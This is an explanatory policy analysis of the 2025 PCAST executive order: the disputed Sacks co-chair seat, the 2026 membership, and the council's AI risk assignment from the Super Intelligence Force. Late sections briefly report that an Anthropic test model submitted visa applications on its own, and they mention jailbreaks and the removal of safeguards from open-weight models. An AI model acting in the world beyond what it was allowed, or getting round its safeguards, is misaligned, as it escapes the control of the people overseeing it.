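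The earlier orders strengthen this reading. Clinton, George W. Bush, Obama and Biden all wrote that the president would choose the outside co-chair. The 2025 order contains much of Biden's text but omits that power, so it is hard to argue that the order implies it.

A defender of Sacks's position would start from the president's authority over the council. Trump created PCAST and can change its leadership whenever he likes. On March 25 his White House publicly named Sacks as co-chair, which one could treat as a personal designation that survived the loss of the office a day later. This reading would also fit the history, since Trump picked Sacks to lead the council before he wrote the clause and probably wrote it with Sacks in mind.

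The announcement doesn't look like a change to the order, which weakens this argument. When the White House published it, Sacks still held the office, so naming him as co-chair only repeated what the order already required. Taylor took it that way, reporting that the announcement "confirmed" roles the order had previewed. The announcement lists the people who "have been appointed" separately, after the sentence about the co-chairs. If Trump's staff knew that Sacks had nearly used up his days, they may have left out the offices on purpose, but the wording alone doesn't show it.

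There is a precedent from Trump's first term for applying the co-chair rules loosely. Obama's 2010 order, still in force in early 2019, gave the government's co-chair seat to the APST. Droegemeier became OSTP director that January without the APST title. According to the Congressional Research Service, OSTP still described him as co-chair of PCAST. In October 2019 Trump removed the mismatch by replacing Obama's order with one that gave the chair to the OSTP director.

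The precedent shows that Trump's White House has been willing to treat someone as co-chair without the required title, but not that this was legally correct. Droegemeier's case was also easier, because he ran the office most closely connected with the council and the council had no active members for him to lead, whereas Sacks had left the office that was his only stated claim to the seat.

Trump could settle the matter with a one-sentence amendment to Section 2 that names Sacks or lets the president choose a co-chair. But no amendment or new designation appears in the Federal Register's notes on the order, as of August 2026, or in the late October summary on the White House page about PCAST. Trump's order extending the council came six months before the problem arose.

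Such a document may still exist, since a president can make a designation in a letter or memorandum that the White House never publishes, and a short notice is easy to miss. The most likely explanation, though, is that the White House kept Sacks as co-chair and nobody saw a need to fix the text.

### Why Clayton does not automatically take the seat

In October 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) uses Sacks's old nickname for him. If the order reserved a seat for the "AI czar", Clayton would now be entitled to it.

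But "czar" is a journalist's word for an official who coordinates policy on some subject. The order reserves the seat for the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and the news of Clayton's appointment does not show that he received that title. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) and Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) both identify him by his intelligence post. Duster's summary of his new job includes coordinating the government's dealings with AI but does not mention cryptocurrency, which was half of Sacks's portfolio.

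The order reserves the seat for the holder of a specific title, and Clayton has taken over only some of the work that went with it. One could argue that the seat should instead go to whoever becomes the president's chief official on AI, since the clause was apparently meant to connect the council to the person running AI policy. Clayton also cannot join as an ordinary member, because he is a federal official. Unless Trump changes the order, he would need one of the offices it names, most obviously that of Special Advisor. The order would not stop him from holding that office along with his intelligence post.

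### What the dispute changes in practice

The uncertainty about Sacks probably makes little difference to most of the council's work. The president can take advice from anyone, and the order gives nobody a right to challenge Sacks's position in court. An agency could in theory refuse a request from Sacks by arguing that he isn't a co-chair, but Kratsios could then make the request himself, since nobody disputes that he is one.

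Oddly, PCAST's leadership has come to resemble what Biden's order provided for, with the science adviser sharing the chair with someone from outside the government's regular staff. But Sacks spent the previous year making the policies that the council might now examine. For example, he presided over a loosening of limits on AI chip shipments to China. He also told Bloomberg that he would continue to help advance Trump's AI policy framework. He is therefore unlikely to provide the independence that is the usual reason for having an outside co-chair.

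The case also weakens the best textual evidence that the order gives the council an AI focus. If the seat belongs to the office, the AI adviser's place may well have been empty since March 2026, and the only certain co-chair is a science adviser with a general brief. If Sacks has kept the seat, he has it because Trump wants him there, not because he holds an AI post. Sacks described the change as a move away from a job limited to AI. According to Bose, he said that as co-chair he could make recommendations on a wider range of technology.

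## Who was appointed, and how the membership compares with earlier councils

Of the 13 people Trump appointed on March 25, 2026, 12 came from companies or investment firms and one came from a university. The order did not require that mix. Its membership clause names four broad fields of expertise, which do not include AI.

### The membership clause

Section 2 of the order limits the council to 24 members. The co-chairs take two of the places, and the US Chief Technology Officer may take a third. That leaves 21 or 22 places for people from outside the federal government, whom the president appoints without a Senate vote.

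These outside members must be "distinguished individuals and representatives" of other sectors, with "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation". The clause does not require a science degree or a minimum number of academics. It is also unclear whether each member needs all four kinds of expertise, but hardly anyone has them all, so Trump presumably meant that the members should cover them as a group.

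Almost any company founder could qualify under "innovation," but "education" is harder to match with the people Trump chose. Martinis, the one professor, teaches physics, and none of the 13 works mainly on schools or education policy. AERA, the education researchers' association, quoted the clause in its notice about the appointments and said they signaled an emphasis on AI and quantum technologies. FACA separately requires advisory panels to be balanced.

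Trump used the same criteria for his 2019 council. The DOE Office of Science, whose department funds the council, describes the 2019 membership with the same four fields in the same order. An archived page from George W. Bush's administration, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)*, instead calls for expertise in science, technology and their impact on the nation. That last criterion arguably gave social scientists a better claim to a seat than Trump's "innovation" does.

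### The limit of 24 and the open seats

According to the same archived page, Bush's council could have up to 45 outside members, far more than any later council. When Trump set up his council in 2019, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the White House planned for 16 members, plus the director of OSTP as chair and 17th member.

Trump's limit of 24 members is a quarter lower than the one Biden left behind, but seven higher than his own in 2019. Biden's order allowed 26 members at first, and he raised the limit to 32 on September 13, 2021, according to the archived White House page on his council. *Biden Names President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (Thomas, Ambrose and Schwarber, 2021) reported that he named 27 people nine days later, which brought the total to 30, four more than the original limit. FedScoop compared Trump's 24 with the original 26 in January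 2025, which made the cut look small.

Reports differ on how many seats Trump left open in March 2026. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, told Nature that Trump could name as many as 11 more people, in an article that Scientific American republished. That figure subtracts the 13 appointees from the 24 seats. *Trump staffs science and technology panel with non-scientists* gives nine, which is the better figure because the order also counts the co-chairs as members. The number would fall to eight if Kratsios added the Chief Technology Officer. The doubt about Sacks's position probably doesn't free a seat for anyone else, since the order reserves his seat for the Special Advisor even when nobody holds that office.

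### The 13 appointees

Trump appointed the members a few weeks after House Democrats asked about the council's status, according to FedScoop. The posts below combine the lists from FedScoop, Taylor and ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal leadership.

| Field | Appointee | Post in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and chips | Jensen Huang | Co-founder and CEO of Nvidia |
| AI and chips | Lisa Su | Chair and CEO of AMD |
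| AI and chips | Sergey Brin | Co-founder of Google, former president of its parent company, Alphabet |
| AI and chips | Mark Zuckerberg | Co-founder and CEO of Meta |
| Software, cloud and computers | Larry Ellison | Co-founder, executive chairman and chief technology officer of Oracle |
| Software, cloud and computers | Safra Catz | Vice chair and former CEO of Oracle |
| Software, cloud and computers | Michael Dell | Founder and CEO of Dell Technologies |
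| Venture capital | Marc Andreessen | Co-founder and general partner of Andreessen Horowitz |
| Venture capital | David Friedberg | Investor, founder and former CEO of The Climate Corporation, a farm technology company |
| Nuclear and fusion energy | Jacob DeWitte | Co-founder and CEO of Oklo, a nuclear reactor company |
| Nuclear and fusion energy | Bob Mumgaard | Co-founder and CEO of Commonwealth Fusion Systems |
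| Quantum | John Martinis | Physics professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara |
| Crypto | Fred Ehrsam | Co-founder of Coinbase, CEO of a neurotechnology start-up |

ExecutiveGov still calls Catz the chief executive of Oracle, a job that Taylor says she no longer holds.

The sorting by field is rough. Meta is best known for social media, but it also develops AI models. Ehrsam became known in cryptocurrency, but his current company works on technology for the brain. Martinis, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics, has worked in both industry and academia, and ExecutiveGov's list connects him with Google's quantum computing group. Friedberg, who hosts a podcast with David Sacks, could be in several rows.

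Seven of the 13 (the first seven in the table) come from companies that develop AI or sell the chips, computers and data center services it runs on. The two energy executives could count too, since data centers need a lot of electricity. But Trump also had reason to want them because his administration aims to quadruple American nuclear power by 2050, as Scientific American notes.

Two of the members had served before, Su under Biden and Dell under George W. Bush.

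### Additions and departures since March 2026

When the White House announced the 13 members, it promised more "in the near future". No further appointments appear to have followed by early December 2026, more than eight months later. The White House page on the council, updated on October 26, refers only to Trump's appointment of the "first members". Whether all 13 still serve is less certain, because a member of an unpaid panel can resign without any announcement.

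Some turnover would be normal. Biden's council lost several members over its three years of work, including Ash Carter, a former secretary of defense, who died in 2022, and Marvin Adams, a nuclear engineer who left for a government job. PCAST's own final roster has 28 names, including Frances Colón, a climate policy expert who had resigned in October 2024.

### University scientists and chief executives

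Taylor, who covers science policy for the American Institute of Physics, compared the new list with Trump's first council. Eight of that council's 15 members were university scientists. The other seven came from industry, where two were chief executives and five ran research departments or were chief technology officers. Of the 13 people on the 2026 list, one was a university scientist and nearly all the others were current or former chief executives. Taylor found that the councils of Clinton, George W. Bush, Obama and Biden had resembled Trump's first one, with a mix of university researchers and senior technical people from companies.

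The next table adds Biden's council to the comparison.

| Council | Outside members counted | Universities | Companies and investment firms | Other | Current chief executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, 2019–2021 | 15 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Biden, 2021–2025 | 27 | 18 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Trump, 2026 | 13 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 7 |

The first row is Taylor's count. The second counts the people on PCAST's final roster by the main post listed for each, excluding the government co-chair, Arati Prabhakar. "Universities" includes presidents, deans and one retired professor. "Other" covers a former head of a charitable foundation, a former government scientist and Colón, who worked at a think tank. The third row uses the posts in the table of appointees and excludes Kratsios and Sacks.

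Other counts differ. Scientific American counted 13 members besides the chair on Trump's first council, seven of them academics. Taylor may have counted the chair, Kelvin Droegemeier, as the eighth because he had come from the University of Oklahoma, but the totals would still differ by one. For Biden's council, Scientific American counted 28 members besides the chairs, 19 of them academics. The 28 are probably everyone who served at any point, since Biden named 27 in September 2021 and one more joined later.

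On either count, academics held a little over half the seats on Trump's first council and about two-thirds on Biden's, compared with one in 13 now.

Trump chose the members of both his councils under the same four criteria. The first council ended up with eight university scientists and the second has one, so the wording of the criteria can't explain the change.

### Chief scientists under Biden, chief executives under Trump

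Several companies with members on Trump's council also had members on Biden's. From Nvidia, Biden appointed Bill Dally, the chief scientist, while Trump appointed Huang, the chief executive. From Google, Biden chose Phil Venables, who ran information security for its cloud business, and Trump chose one of the company's founders. Both presidents appointed AMD's Su. Biden also appointed Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a longtime AI researcher. Microsoft has nobody on the present council, and none of the 13 members holds a research post in AI.

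The AI industry was already represented on PCAST before 2026, but it now has a larger share of the seats. Dally, Horvitz, Su and Venables were four of the 27 outside members on Biden's council, or 15%, compared with seven of 13 now. They also served alongside academics who could question their claims about computing, such as wireless communications expert Andrea Goldsmith and mathematician Terence Tao.

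Earlier councils also had rich executives. Obama's included Eric Schmidt of Google and Craig Mundie of Microsoft, according to PCAST's (2017) list of accomplishments. Biden's first group included the billionaire Penny Pritzker, a former secretary of commerce who is neither a scientist nor an engineer, as Thomas and colleagues point out. Such members were a minority on these councils, which had many researchers.

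### How many of the members are scientists

Some of the criticism counts only university scientists as scientists. Scientific American's headline refers to "just one scientist" on the council, but the article reports that three of the chief executives have doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology: Su in electrical engineering, DeWitte in nuclear engineering and Mumgaard, whose company is trying to build a fusion power plant, in applied plasma physics. Laura Greene, a physicist who served on Biden's council, called both Martinis and Su outstanding in science and technology.

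Brin, Huang and Su are also members of the National Academy of Engineering, which elects engineers for distinguished work, according to the academy's *NAE Members Appointed to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). The council therefore has more than one member with serious technical standing. Academy membership is still much lower than on Biden's council, where 20 of the 28 members belonged to one of the three national academies, by the White House's count at the time.

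A fairer complaint is that Martinis is the only member whose current job is mainly research. The others may understand research very well, but most of them work mainly as company executives or investors.

### The objection that the council is too narrow

The evolutionary biologist Vaughan Cooper complained that the council has "not a single biologist". He argued in a post quoted by Scientific American that this leaves the country badly unprepared for an age of biotechnology, "a race we are already beginning to lose".

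The purpose section of Trump's order strengthens this objection, because it lists advanced biotechnology alongside AI and quantum computing. At least four members have direct ties to AI, and a Nobel laureate represents quantum computing. The closest the council comes to biotechnology is Friedberg's background in farming technology and Ehrsam's start-up. The roster is therefore narrow by the order's own priorities, as well as in comparison with Biden's council.

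Medicine is no better represented. Biden's council included two physicians (Lisa Cooper and Sue Desmond-Hellmann), an immunologist who had led research at the drug company Biogen, and the head of a medical device company. It also had specialists in atmospheric science, ecology, nutrition, economics and social psychology. It sent the president reports on patient safety, nutrition research, groundwater and fighting wildfires. The present members could request briefings on such subjects, but they are less likely to think of proposing a study of groundwater.

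The members' backgrounds are also a poor match for the focus on the American workforce that the White House announced when it named them. Huang and Zuckerberg know a lot about what AI systems can do and which jobs their own companies expect to change, but the 13 members include no labor economist and nobody from a union or a community college. Biden's council at least had an economist, Jonathan Levin of Stanford.

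The gap is smaller for the council's statutory work. Its duties under the act on computing research require knowledge of supercomputers and networks, which many members have. Its other statutory job is to review the federal nanotechnology program. The council has no obvious nanotechnology specialist, but modern chips have parts measured in nanometers, so Su and Huang have some familiarity with the subject. The 2003 act also requires the council to judge whether the program deals properly with environmental and ethical concerns, and they would be less help with that.

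Evans was not surprised by the list because he thinks PCAST's membership has historically reflected the president's priorities. Deborah Stine, who worked on the staff of Obama's council, said much the same, according to Rock-Torcivia. Their explanation doesn't answer the objection, because a president who picks people who share his priorities will get a council that is weakest on the subjects he neglects, where he has the most to learn from it.

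### The case for people who build the technology

The best argument for Trump's choices is that people who build a technology know things about it that outsiders don't. Suppose the president asked how quickly the country could add electricity for AI data centers. Huang knows how much power his next chips will need, Ellison's company builds and rents out computing capacity, and DeWitte has been through the licensing process for a new type of reactor. A professor of energy policy would have to rely on published figures, which are often out of date, and on whatever companies chose to share. Chief executives can also get a president's attention, which advisers need if their advice is to have any effect.

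None of the appointees seems to have made this argument in detail. Zuckerberg and Nvidia both said that the council would help strengthen the country's position in AI, according to The American Bazaar. That is a prediction about results, but it presumably rests on the same idea. (The article also describes PCAST as a council that "makes decisions" on AI, which it can't do.)

The argument is strongest on technical questions with a practical answer, such as what is slowing down chip production. It is weaker on whether the country should want faster production, or who would lose from it, because building chips gives no special knowledge of either question. It also supports appointing chief scientists at least as strongly as it supports appointing chief executives. Dally probably knows as much about the design of Nvidia's chips as Huang does, and is less involved in selling them. Critics immediately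 raised a separate problem, the members' financial interests in the advice.

The council can also draw on expertise its members lack. According to Scientific American, subcommittees do most of PCAST's work, and staff from the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research center, largely prepare its reports. Trump's order lets the council set up technical advisory groups and mentions their members separately from the council's own, which suggests that outsiders may join. A group of biologists could therefore write most of a report on biotechnology. But under the order such groups only assist the council and give it preliminary information, so council members would still decide whether to start the study and what to recommend.

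### Whether the open seats could restore the balance

Trump's defenders could also reply that the list isn't finished, and his 2019 council is a good precedent. Of the first seven people he appointed that October, six came from companies, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy. The only academic was Birgitta Whaley, a chemistry professor at Berkeley. OSTP said the next group would include more academic researchers, and the title of E&E News' *Trump adds academics to industry-stacked science panel* indicates that it did.

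The precedent is weaker for the present council, partly because university scientists would hold a smaller share of outside places than on Trump's first council even if he gave them all nine open seats. They would then hold 10 of 22 outside places, or 45%. Ten would match the minimum number of academics that, by Scientific American's count, every other president's PCAST has had since 2001. In addition, OSTP specifically promised academics in 2019, while the White House promised only more members in March 2026.

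Trump may not fill all the seats. The order sets a maximum but no minimum, and his first council never reached the 16 outside members he had planned. Even so, two or three good appointments would address much of the criticism. A biologist, a physician and a labor economist would fill the most obvious gaps and leave six seats open.

### Who was left out

The council has many AI executives, but it leaves out some of the most important AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, are not on the list. In Goldman's headline, Trump "excludes" Musk and Altman, which suggests a deliberate snub. It may have been one, but a name can be missing from a first list for other reasons, such as a candidate declining or late paperwork.

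Google and Meta are the only large developers of AI models with someone on the council, and two members, Huang and Su, run companies that make the chips such developers buy. This matters on questions such as export limits. Chip makers generally gain from selling to more countries, while a developer that competes with foreign laboratories may prefer tighter limits. Because Huang and Su are members and Amodei is not, the council is likely to hear the chip makers' view more often.

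The council also has no independent specialist in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Brin and Zuckerberg can draw on safety staff at their companies, but those staff would be assessing their own employers' products. The order directs the council to seek ideas from outside groups, so it could invite Altman, Amodei or their critics to a meeting, though they would have no say in the final advice.

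## How the council receives requests and produces advice on AI

On October 15, 2026, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed to commission PCAST to write a report on AI risk. No earlier AI assignment for the current council is publicly known, and the council had apparently not yet met. The White House scheduled a meeting for November 6 and then canceled it.

A request like this goes through several stages before the president sees any advice. Sections 3 and 4 of the order describe most of them, and the practice of earlier councils indicates the rest.

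### Who can ask for advice

Section 3 of the executive order requires the council to answer requests from the president, the co-chairs and the NSTC. It does not have to answer anyone else. A cabinet secretary, a senator or the head of an AI company can suggest a study, but the council may ignore the suggestion.

A request doesn't have to be in writing or have a deadline, and the White House doesn't have to announce it. For example, Kratsios could phone a member and ask for a memo on AI chips. The lack of published requests before October 2026 is therefore poor evidence that nobody had made any.

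### Consulting outside groups

Once the council has a question, it must seek ideas from a "broad range of stakeholders". For a report on AI risk, these stakeholders could include OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities.

This duty is looser than the one federal agencies usually have when they issue regulations, which is to publish a draft, take public comments and answer the significant ones. PCAST only has to ask for ideas. It can choose whom to invite, and the order doesn't require it to publish what they send or explain why it disagreed with them. If it invited only chip companies to a session on export limits, it would arguably fall short of a "broad range", but nobody could enforce the requirement.

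### Subcommittees and technical groups

A council of busy chief executives is unlikely to draft a long report itself. Section 4 lets it create standing subcommittees, which can work on a field for as long as the council exists, and ad hoc groups for single tasks. For the risk report, it could set up an ad hoc group for each subject the task force chose and recruit biologists and computer security researchers to provide expertise its own members lack.

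Since such groups only assist the council, a biosecurity group could not send its findings to the president or the task force as the council's advice. The full council could soften the findings or leave them out of its advice.

### Agency information and classified material

A lot of the evidence on AI risk is not public. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign hacking that they don't publish, and AI companies know how their unreleased models behave in tests.

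The order's clause on agency information helps with the first kind of evidence. But agencies only have to supply what the council's functions require, so they have some room to object that a request from the co-chairs goes beyond that.

But the clause binds only the government, so PCAST can't make a company disclose its safety tests. It can ask the company, or it can ask an agency for what the company has already told the government. Asking an agency may become more useful, because Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system for AI labs to report problems to the government, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The reports should give early warning of security breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). However, federal law restricts what an agency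 can do with a company's trade secrets, and a lab would have good reason to object if details of its weaknesses went to Mark Zuckerberg or another competitor on the council.

Under the clearance clause, the co-chairs can request clearances for people on subcommittees and ad hoc groups as well as council members, so a university virologist could in principle study classified assessments of biological weapons without joining PCAST. A background investigation for top-secret access can easily take longer than the 120 days the task force has for its work, though people who already hold clearances could start sooner. Some members may well have them, because their companies sell to defense and intelligence agencies, but the government doesn't normally publish who holds a clearance.

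### Money and staff from the Department of Energy

The Department of Energy pays for PCAST and gives it "administrative and technical support", but only from funds that Congress has appropriated. The order sets no minimum level of funding. Since members are unpaid, most of the cost is for staff, meetings and travel.

The department also handles the council's practical arrangements. It posts the meeting dates on its website, and its spokesperson confirmed the cancellation in November. The scope of "technical support" is less clear. The department runs 17 national laboratories, whose specialists in supercomputing, cybersecurity and biological threats could help greatly with a report on AI risk if the council asked for them. The order gives the energy secretary no veto over a study, but a slow response to a request for staff could delay one.

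### How advice reaches the president

The order has no instructions for the last stage. It doesn't require a written report, a vote of the members, publication or a reply from the president.

In earlier councils, a working group typically drafted a report, the full council discussed and approved it at a meeting, and the council sent it to the president and published it. The 2025 order does not stop the present council from doing the same, but the co-chairs could also take a short memo to Trump. A memo might influence him more than a long report, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell what the council had advised.

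### Obama's short-notice request in 2014

President Obama gave PCAST an assignment in 2014 much like the one the task force gave it in 2026. That January, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance, Obama asked his adviser John Podesta to lead a White House review of big data and privacy, and asked PCAST to study the technology involved. Both groups published their reports on May 1, about three and a half months later. PCAST advised the government to focus more on how people use data and less on how they collect it.

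A council can produce a serious technical report in under 120 days while a group of officials works on the policy. But Obama's council had been meeting for years by then, and he had requested the report himself.

### The first Trump council's report on "industries of the future"

On June 30, 2020, Trump's first council published *Recommendations for Strengthening American Leadership in Industries of the Future*, a report on economic growth. AI was one of the five fields it covered, along with quantum information science, advanced manufacturing, advanced communications and biotechnology.

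The council's main proposals on AI were to increase federal research spending tenfold over ten years and to put AI research institutes in every state. It also wanted a new kind of institute in which universities, companies and government laboratories would combine several of the five fields and work on everything from basic research to products. A second report, in January 2021, explained how these "Industries of the Future Institutes" could operate. The council was much more concerned with keeping the United States ahead than with the risks.

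Some of this happened, but it's hard to give the council much credit. The National Science Foundation began its national AI research institutes program in 2019, before the report. It announced the first group in August 2020 and had 25 by 2023, half the number needed for one in every state. Trump's February 2020 budget proposal had already called for doubling civilian AI research spending within two years. The combined institutes never appeared under the name the council gave them. The council finished its second report just as Trump was leaving office, and Biden replaced the council a week after his inauguration.

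### Biden's working group on generative AI

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Biden's council formed a working group on generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. Terence Tao and Laura Greene led the group, which asked the public how to encourage good uses of the technology and limit the harm from bad ones. One question was how people could still find trustworthy information when anyone could produce convincing fakes. Outside speakers at a council meeting that month included Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Daron Acemoglu, an economist who has often warned about AI's effects on workers.

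The council discussed the role of AI in research with Biden that September, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Science Advisors Tout Advances in AI Research*. On October 30, 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave PCAST 180 days to send him a report on how AI could help research on major social and global challenges. The order also required the council to make the report public and to discuss what might hold such research back and how scientists could use AI responsibly.

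The council finished *Supercharging Research* at the end of April 2024, roughly on time. It made five main recommendations:

- share basic AI resources, such as computing power, more widely among researchers
- give approved researchers secure access to more federal data
- support joint AI research by universities, companies, agencies and government laboratories
- apply principles of responsible and transparent AI use at every stage of research
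- encourage scientists to try new ways of working with AI

The first of these relied heavily on the National AI Research Resource, a federal program to give researchers computing power they could not otherwise afford. GovCIO Media reported that the program's pilot was distributing its first computing resources at about the time the report appeared. The council was therefore backing a program the government had already begun.

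### What became of the 2024 report

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, and the order that established Biden's council three days later, but some of his later policies were close to what the council's report had recommended on data and computing. His AI action plan of July 2025 supported the National AI Research Resource, and in November 2025 he started the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to combine federal scientific data and supercomputers in a platform for AI research. Nothing shows that Trump's staff took these ideas from the report, and officials in both administrations could easily have reached them without PCAST.

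PCAST did not publish a separate report on the wider questions the working group had raised in 2023, such as what to do about convincing fakes. The group's main product was about research, and it belonged to a council that Trump abolished in his first week. A web page on the group, *PCAST: Working Group on Generative AI*, therefore overstates its influence in describing it as a foundation for later federal AI policy that continued under the new administration.

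Biden's council covered part of what the task force now wants. In February 2024 it published a report on helping power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure withstand cyberattacks and keep working during them. But neither Biden's council nor the council from Trump's first term wrote a general assessment of the dangers of AI.

### The present council's meetings

Trump's first-term council met in November 2019, within a month of its founding order. The present council appears not to have met in the 21 months after its own order. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *THE WEEK OF NOV 2, 2026* (2026) carried the headline "PCAST to hold first meeting." The meeting was scheduled for November 6, more than seven months after Trump appointed the members.

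The council's planned meeting did not take place. *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs* (Sunil, 2026) reported that the Department of Energy's website briefly listed November 13 as the new date, and that the department then sent an email withdrawing that date. The original announcement had said the council would advise the Super Intelligence Force.

The White House did not explain the cancellation, according to 凤凰网's *科技股大跌次日，美国白宫突然取消顶级科技顾问会议* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. Technology shares had fallen sharply the day before, partly because investors feared that a Congress led by Democrats would slow AI development. Rowe (2026), in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*, linked the cancellation to the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections that week. A public session with Zuckerberg and Huang would have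 been awkward then, but the timing is the only evidence for this explanation. A date one week later also appeared briefly, which suggests that at least some officials were trying to reschedule the meeting.

No new date had emerged when these reports appeared, and no later meeting seems to have been reported by early December 2026. The council has no known reports, letters to the president or list of subcommittees. Members may have talked to each other, or to Trump, in private. Several have good access to him as company heads, but what they tell him in that capacity isn't advice from PCAST.

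The order requires the council to meet regularly, and by any ordinary reading of that word it has not. The council has an assignment on AI but, as far as outsiders can tell, has not finished any work on AI or the other subjects in its remit. It is therefore too early to claim that AI has taken over its work.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadline

Trump announced the task force on Sunday, October 4, 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). He had met the leaders of the largest American AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. In September, several of them had signed an AI pledge that Trump called "morally binding".

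Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Its three other leaders are Michael; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who became head of the federal personnel office in 2025. Clayton is also to run a working group on the pledge with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Other members of the task force include cabinet officials and White House staff.

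Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no authority from Congress. Unlike PCAST, it isn't purely advisory, because its leaders belong to agencies that have legal powers. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can sue a company for deceiving its customers. But the task force itself can't make rules for AI companies, and the White House says it discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

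At that meeting, on October 15, the members adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The period ends on February 12, 2027, if the day after the meeting counts as day one. This deadline applies to the task force, and none of the coverage gives a separate date for PCAST's report. The task force would need the report some weeks earlier to make much use of it.

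The task force's leaders also warned AI companies that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents or "a failure to take responsibility". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

### What the risk report is supposed to cover

The task force named three areas for the report. They are broad, and the brief announcement did not define them.

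The first is cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection. AI systems that can find weaknesses in software help both defenders and attackers. PCAST could assess which side benefits more now, and which power companies, hospitals or water systems are least prepared. The current members know this area better than the others because Brin, Ellison and Dell have all built companies that sell or run computer systems on a huge scale.

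AI raises biosecurity concerns because it is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both helpful and harmful uses. A model that helps a scientist design a vaccine may also help someone make a virus more dangerous. To judge how much extra help a model gives, the council would have to know what people can already find in textbooks and how hard the laboratory work is. The council has no biologist, so it would depend almost entirely on a technical group and the government's own specialists.

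The last area is "model control and accountability". Control presumably means whether people can keep a model doing what they intend and stop it when necessary, and accountability presumably means who must answer for it when they fail. The visa case raises both questions. Of all the areas, the council's AI executives have the most direct knowledge of this one and the most at stake in it, since stronger accountability could mean more liability for their own companies.

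The order's purpose section does not mention such risks, but all three areas relate to national and homeland security, which the functions section covers. The task force's request for the report therefore fell within the council's remit.

### Which channel the request fits

A bigger problem is that the council does not have to respond to requests from the Super Intelligence Force, and leading the force does not make Clayton a co-chair of the council.

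This is easy to get around. Trump, or Kratsios as co-chair, could adopt the request as his own, which would oblige the council to respond. The NSTC could also ask, and the answer would then reach its members, who run many of the departments with a stake in AI. Or the council could take up the subject under its general duty to advise the president and let Trump pass the report to the task force.

Someone in the White House most likely treated the request as coming from Trump or a co-chair. The task force exists because Trump wanted it, and an official who organized a PCAST meeting on its behalf is unlikely to have acted against Kratsios's wishes. None of the coverage identifies which channel the White House used, and the public announcement was enough for ordinary purposes.

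The choice of channel could still matter in small ways. If the request came only from the task force, the order would not require the council to answer it. PCAST normally advises the president, but a report written for Clayton's task force would go to officials with their own policies before it reached Trump. Biden's 2023 assignment avoided both problems because he put the subject, the deadline and the duty to publish in an executive order. No similar document is known for the 2026 report, so there is no public commitment to release it.

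### Sacks's views on AI risk

Sacks, whose status as the council's co-chair is disputed, has little sympathy for the worries behind the report and has argued publicly that fears about AI are overblown. In a CBS News story from about September 2026, he said AI developers are responsible for making sure their technology is safe.

He had made the argument at greater length in an August 2025 post on X. He wrote that people who feared disaster had expected one company's model to start improving itself and race ahead of the others. Instead, he said, the leading models had remained similar in ability, and each still needed people to give it instructions and check its work. He considered this a healthy market, with power spread among several companies. Two months later, he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulations that would hurt its smaller rivals. He has been more concerned that governments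 will use AI to monitor people and control what they can read.

His point about competition has some merit, because it is harder for any one company to dominate when it has several rivals. It is less reassuring about the task force's questions. Five equally capable models that can help design a virus are no safer than one, and probably less safe, since someone turned away by one company can try another. His point about human supervision has also weakened since 2025, as AI systems have come to do much longer tasks with little help. The Anthropic model that submitted visa applications is a modest example. It acted in the outside world in a way that worried the government, though the coverage mentions no catastrophic harm.

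Sacks's view that developers are responsible for safety is easier to reconcile with the task force's work, because the warning to AI companies rests on the same idea. The disagreement is about what the government should do when a developer fails, so a report on accountability would have to be specific about that.

As co-chair, Sacks could influence the report without editing it, because he has a say over information requests, clearances and technical groups. A co-chair who thinks a danger is imaginary is unlikely to push hard for evidence of it. The task force limited his influence by publicly naming the three areas, since readers would notice if the report omitted one. Council members could also press for a fuller study than Sacks wants, but few of them have an obvious reason to.

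### What others want from the task force

In October, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) summarized priorities that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, set out for the task force. They include industry self-regulation, the security of open-weight models and talks with China. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained numbers that make them work, so anyone can download the models, run them and remove their safeguards.

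Self-regulation is already under consideration. Clayton may allow the AI companies to set up an organization that would write safety and security standards for its members, as Daws explains. Stockbrokers in the United States have a similar body, and Clayton knows the model well from his years as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. However, that body operates under close government supervision and can fine or expel its members. A PCAST report could explain what an AI equivalent would have to test and how often. Such advice would be odd in that some of the council's members would be recommending how an organization should supervise their own companies.

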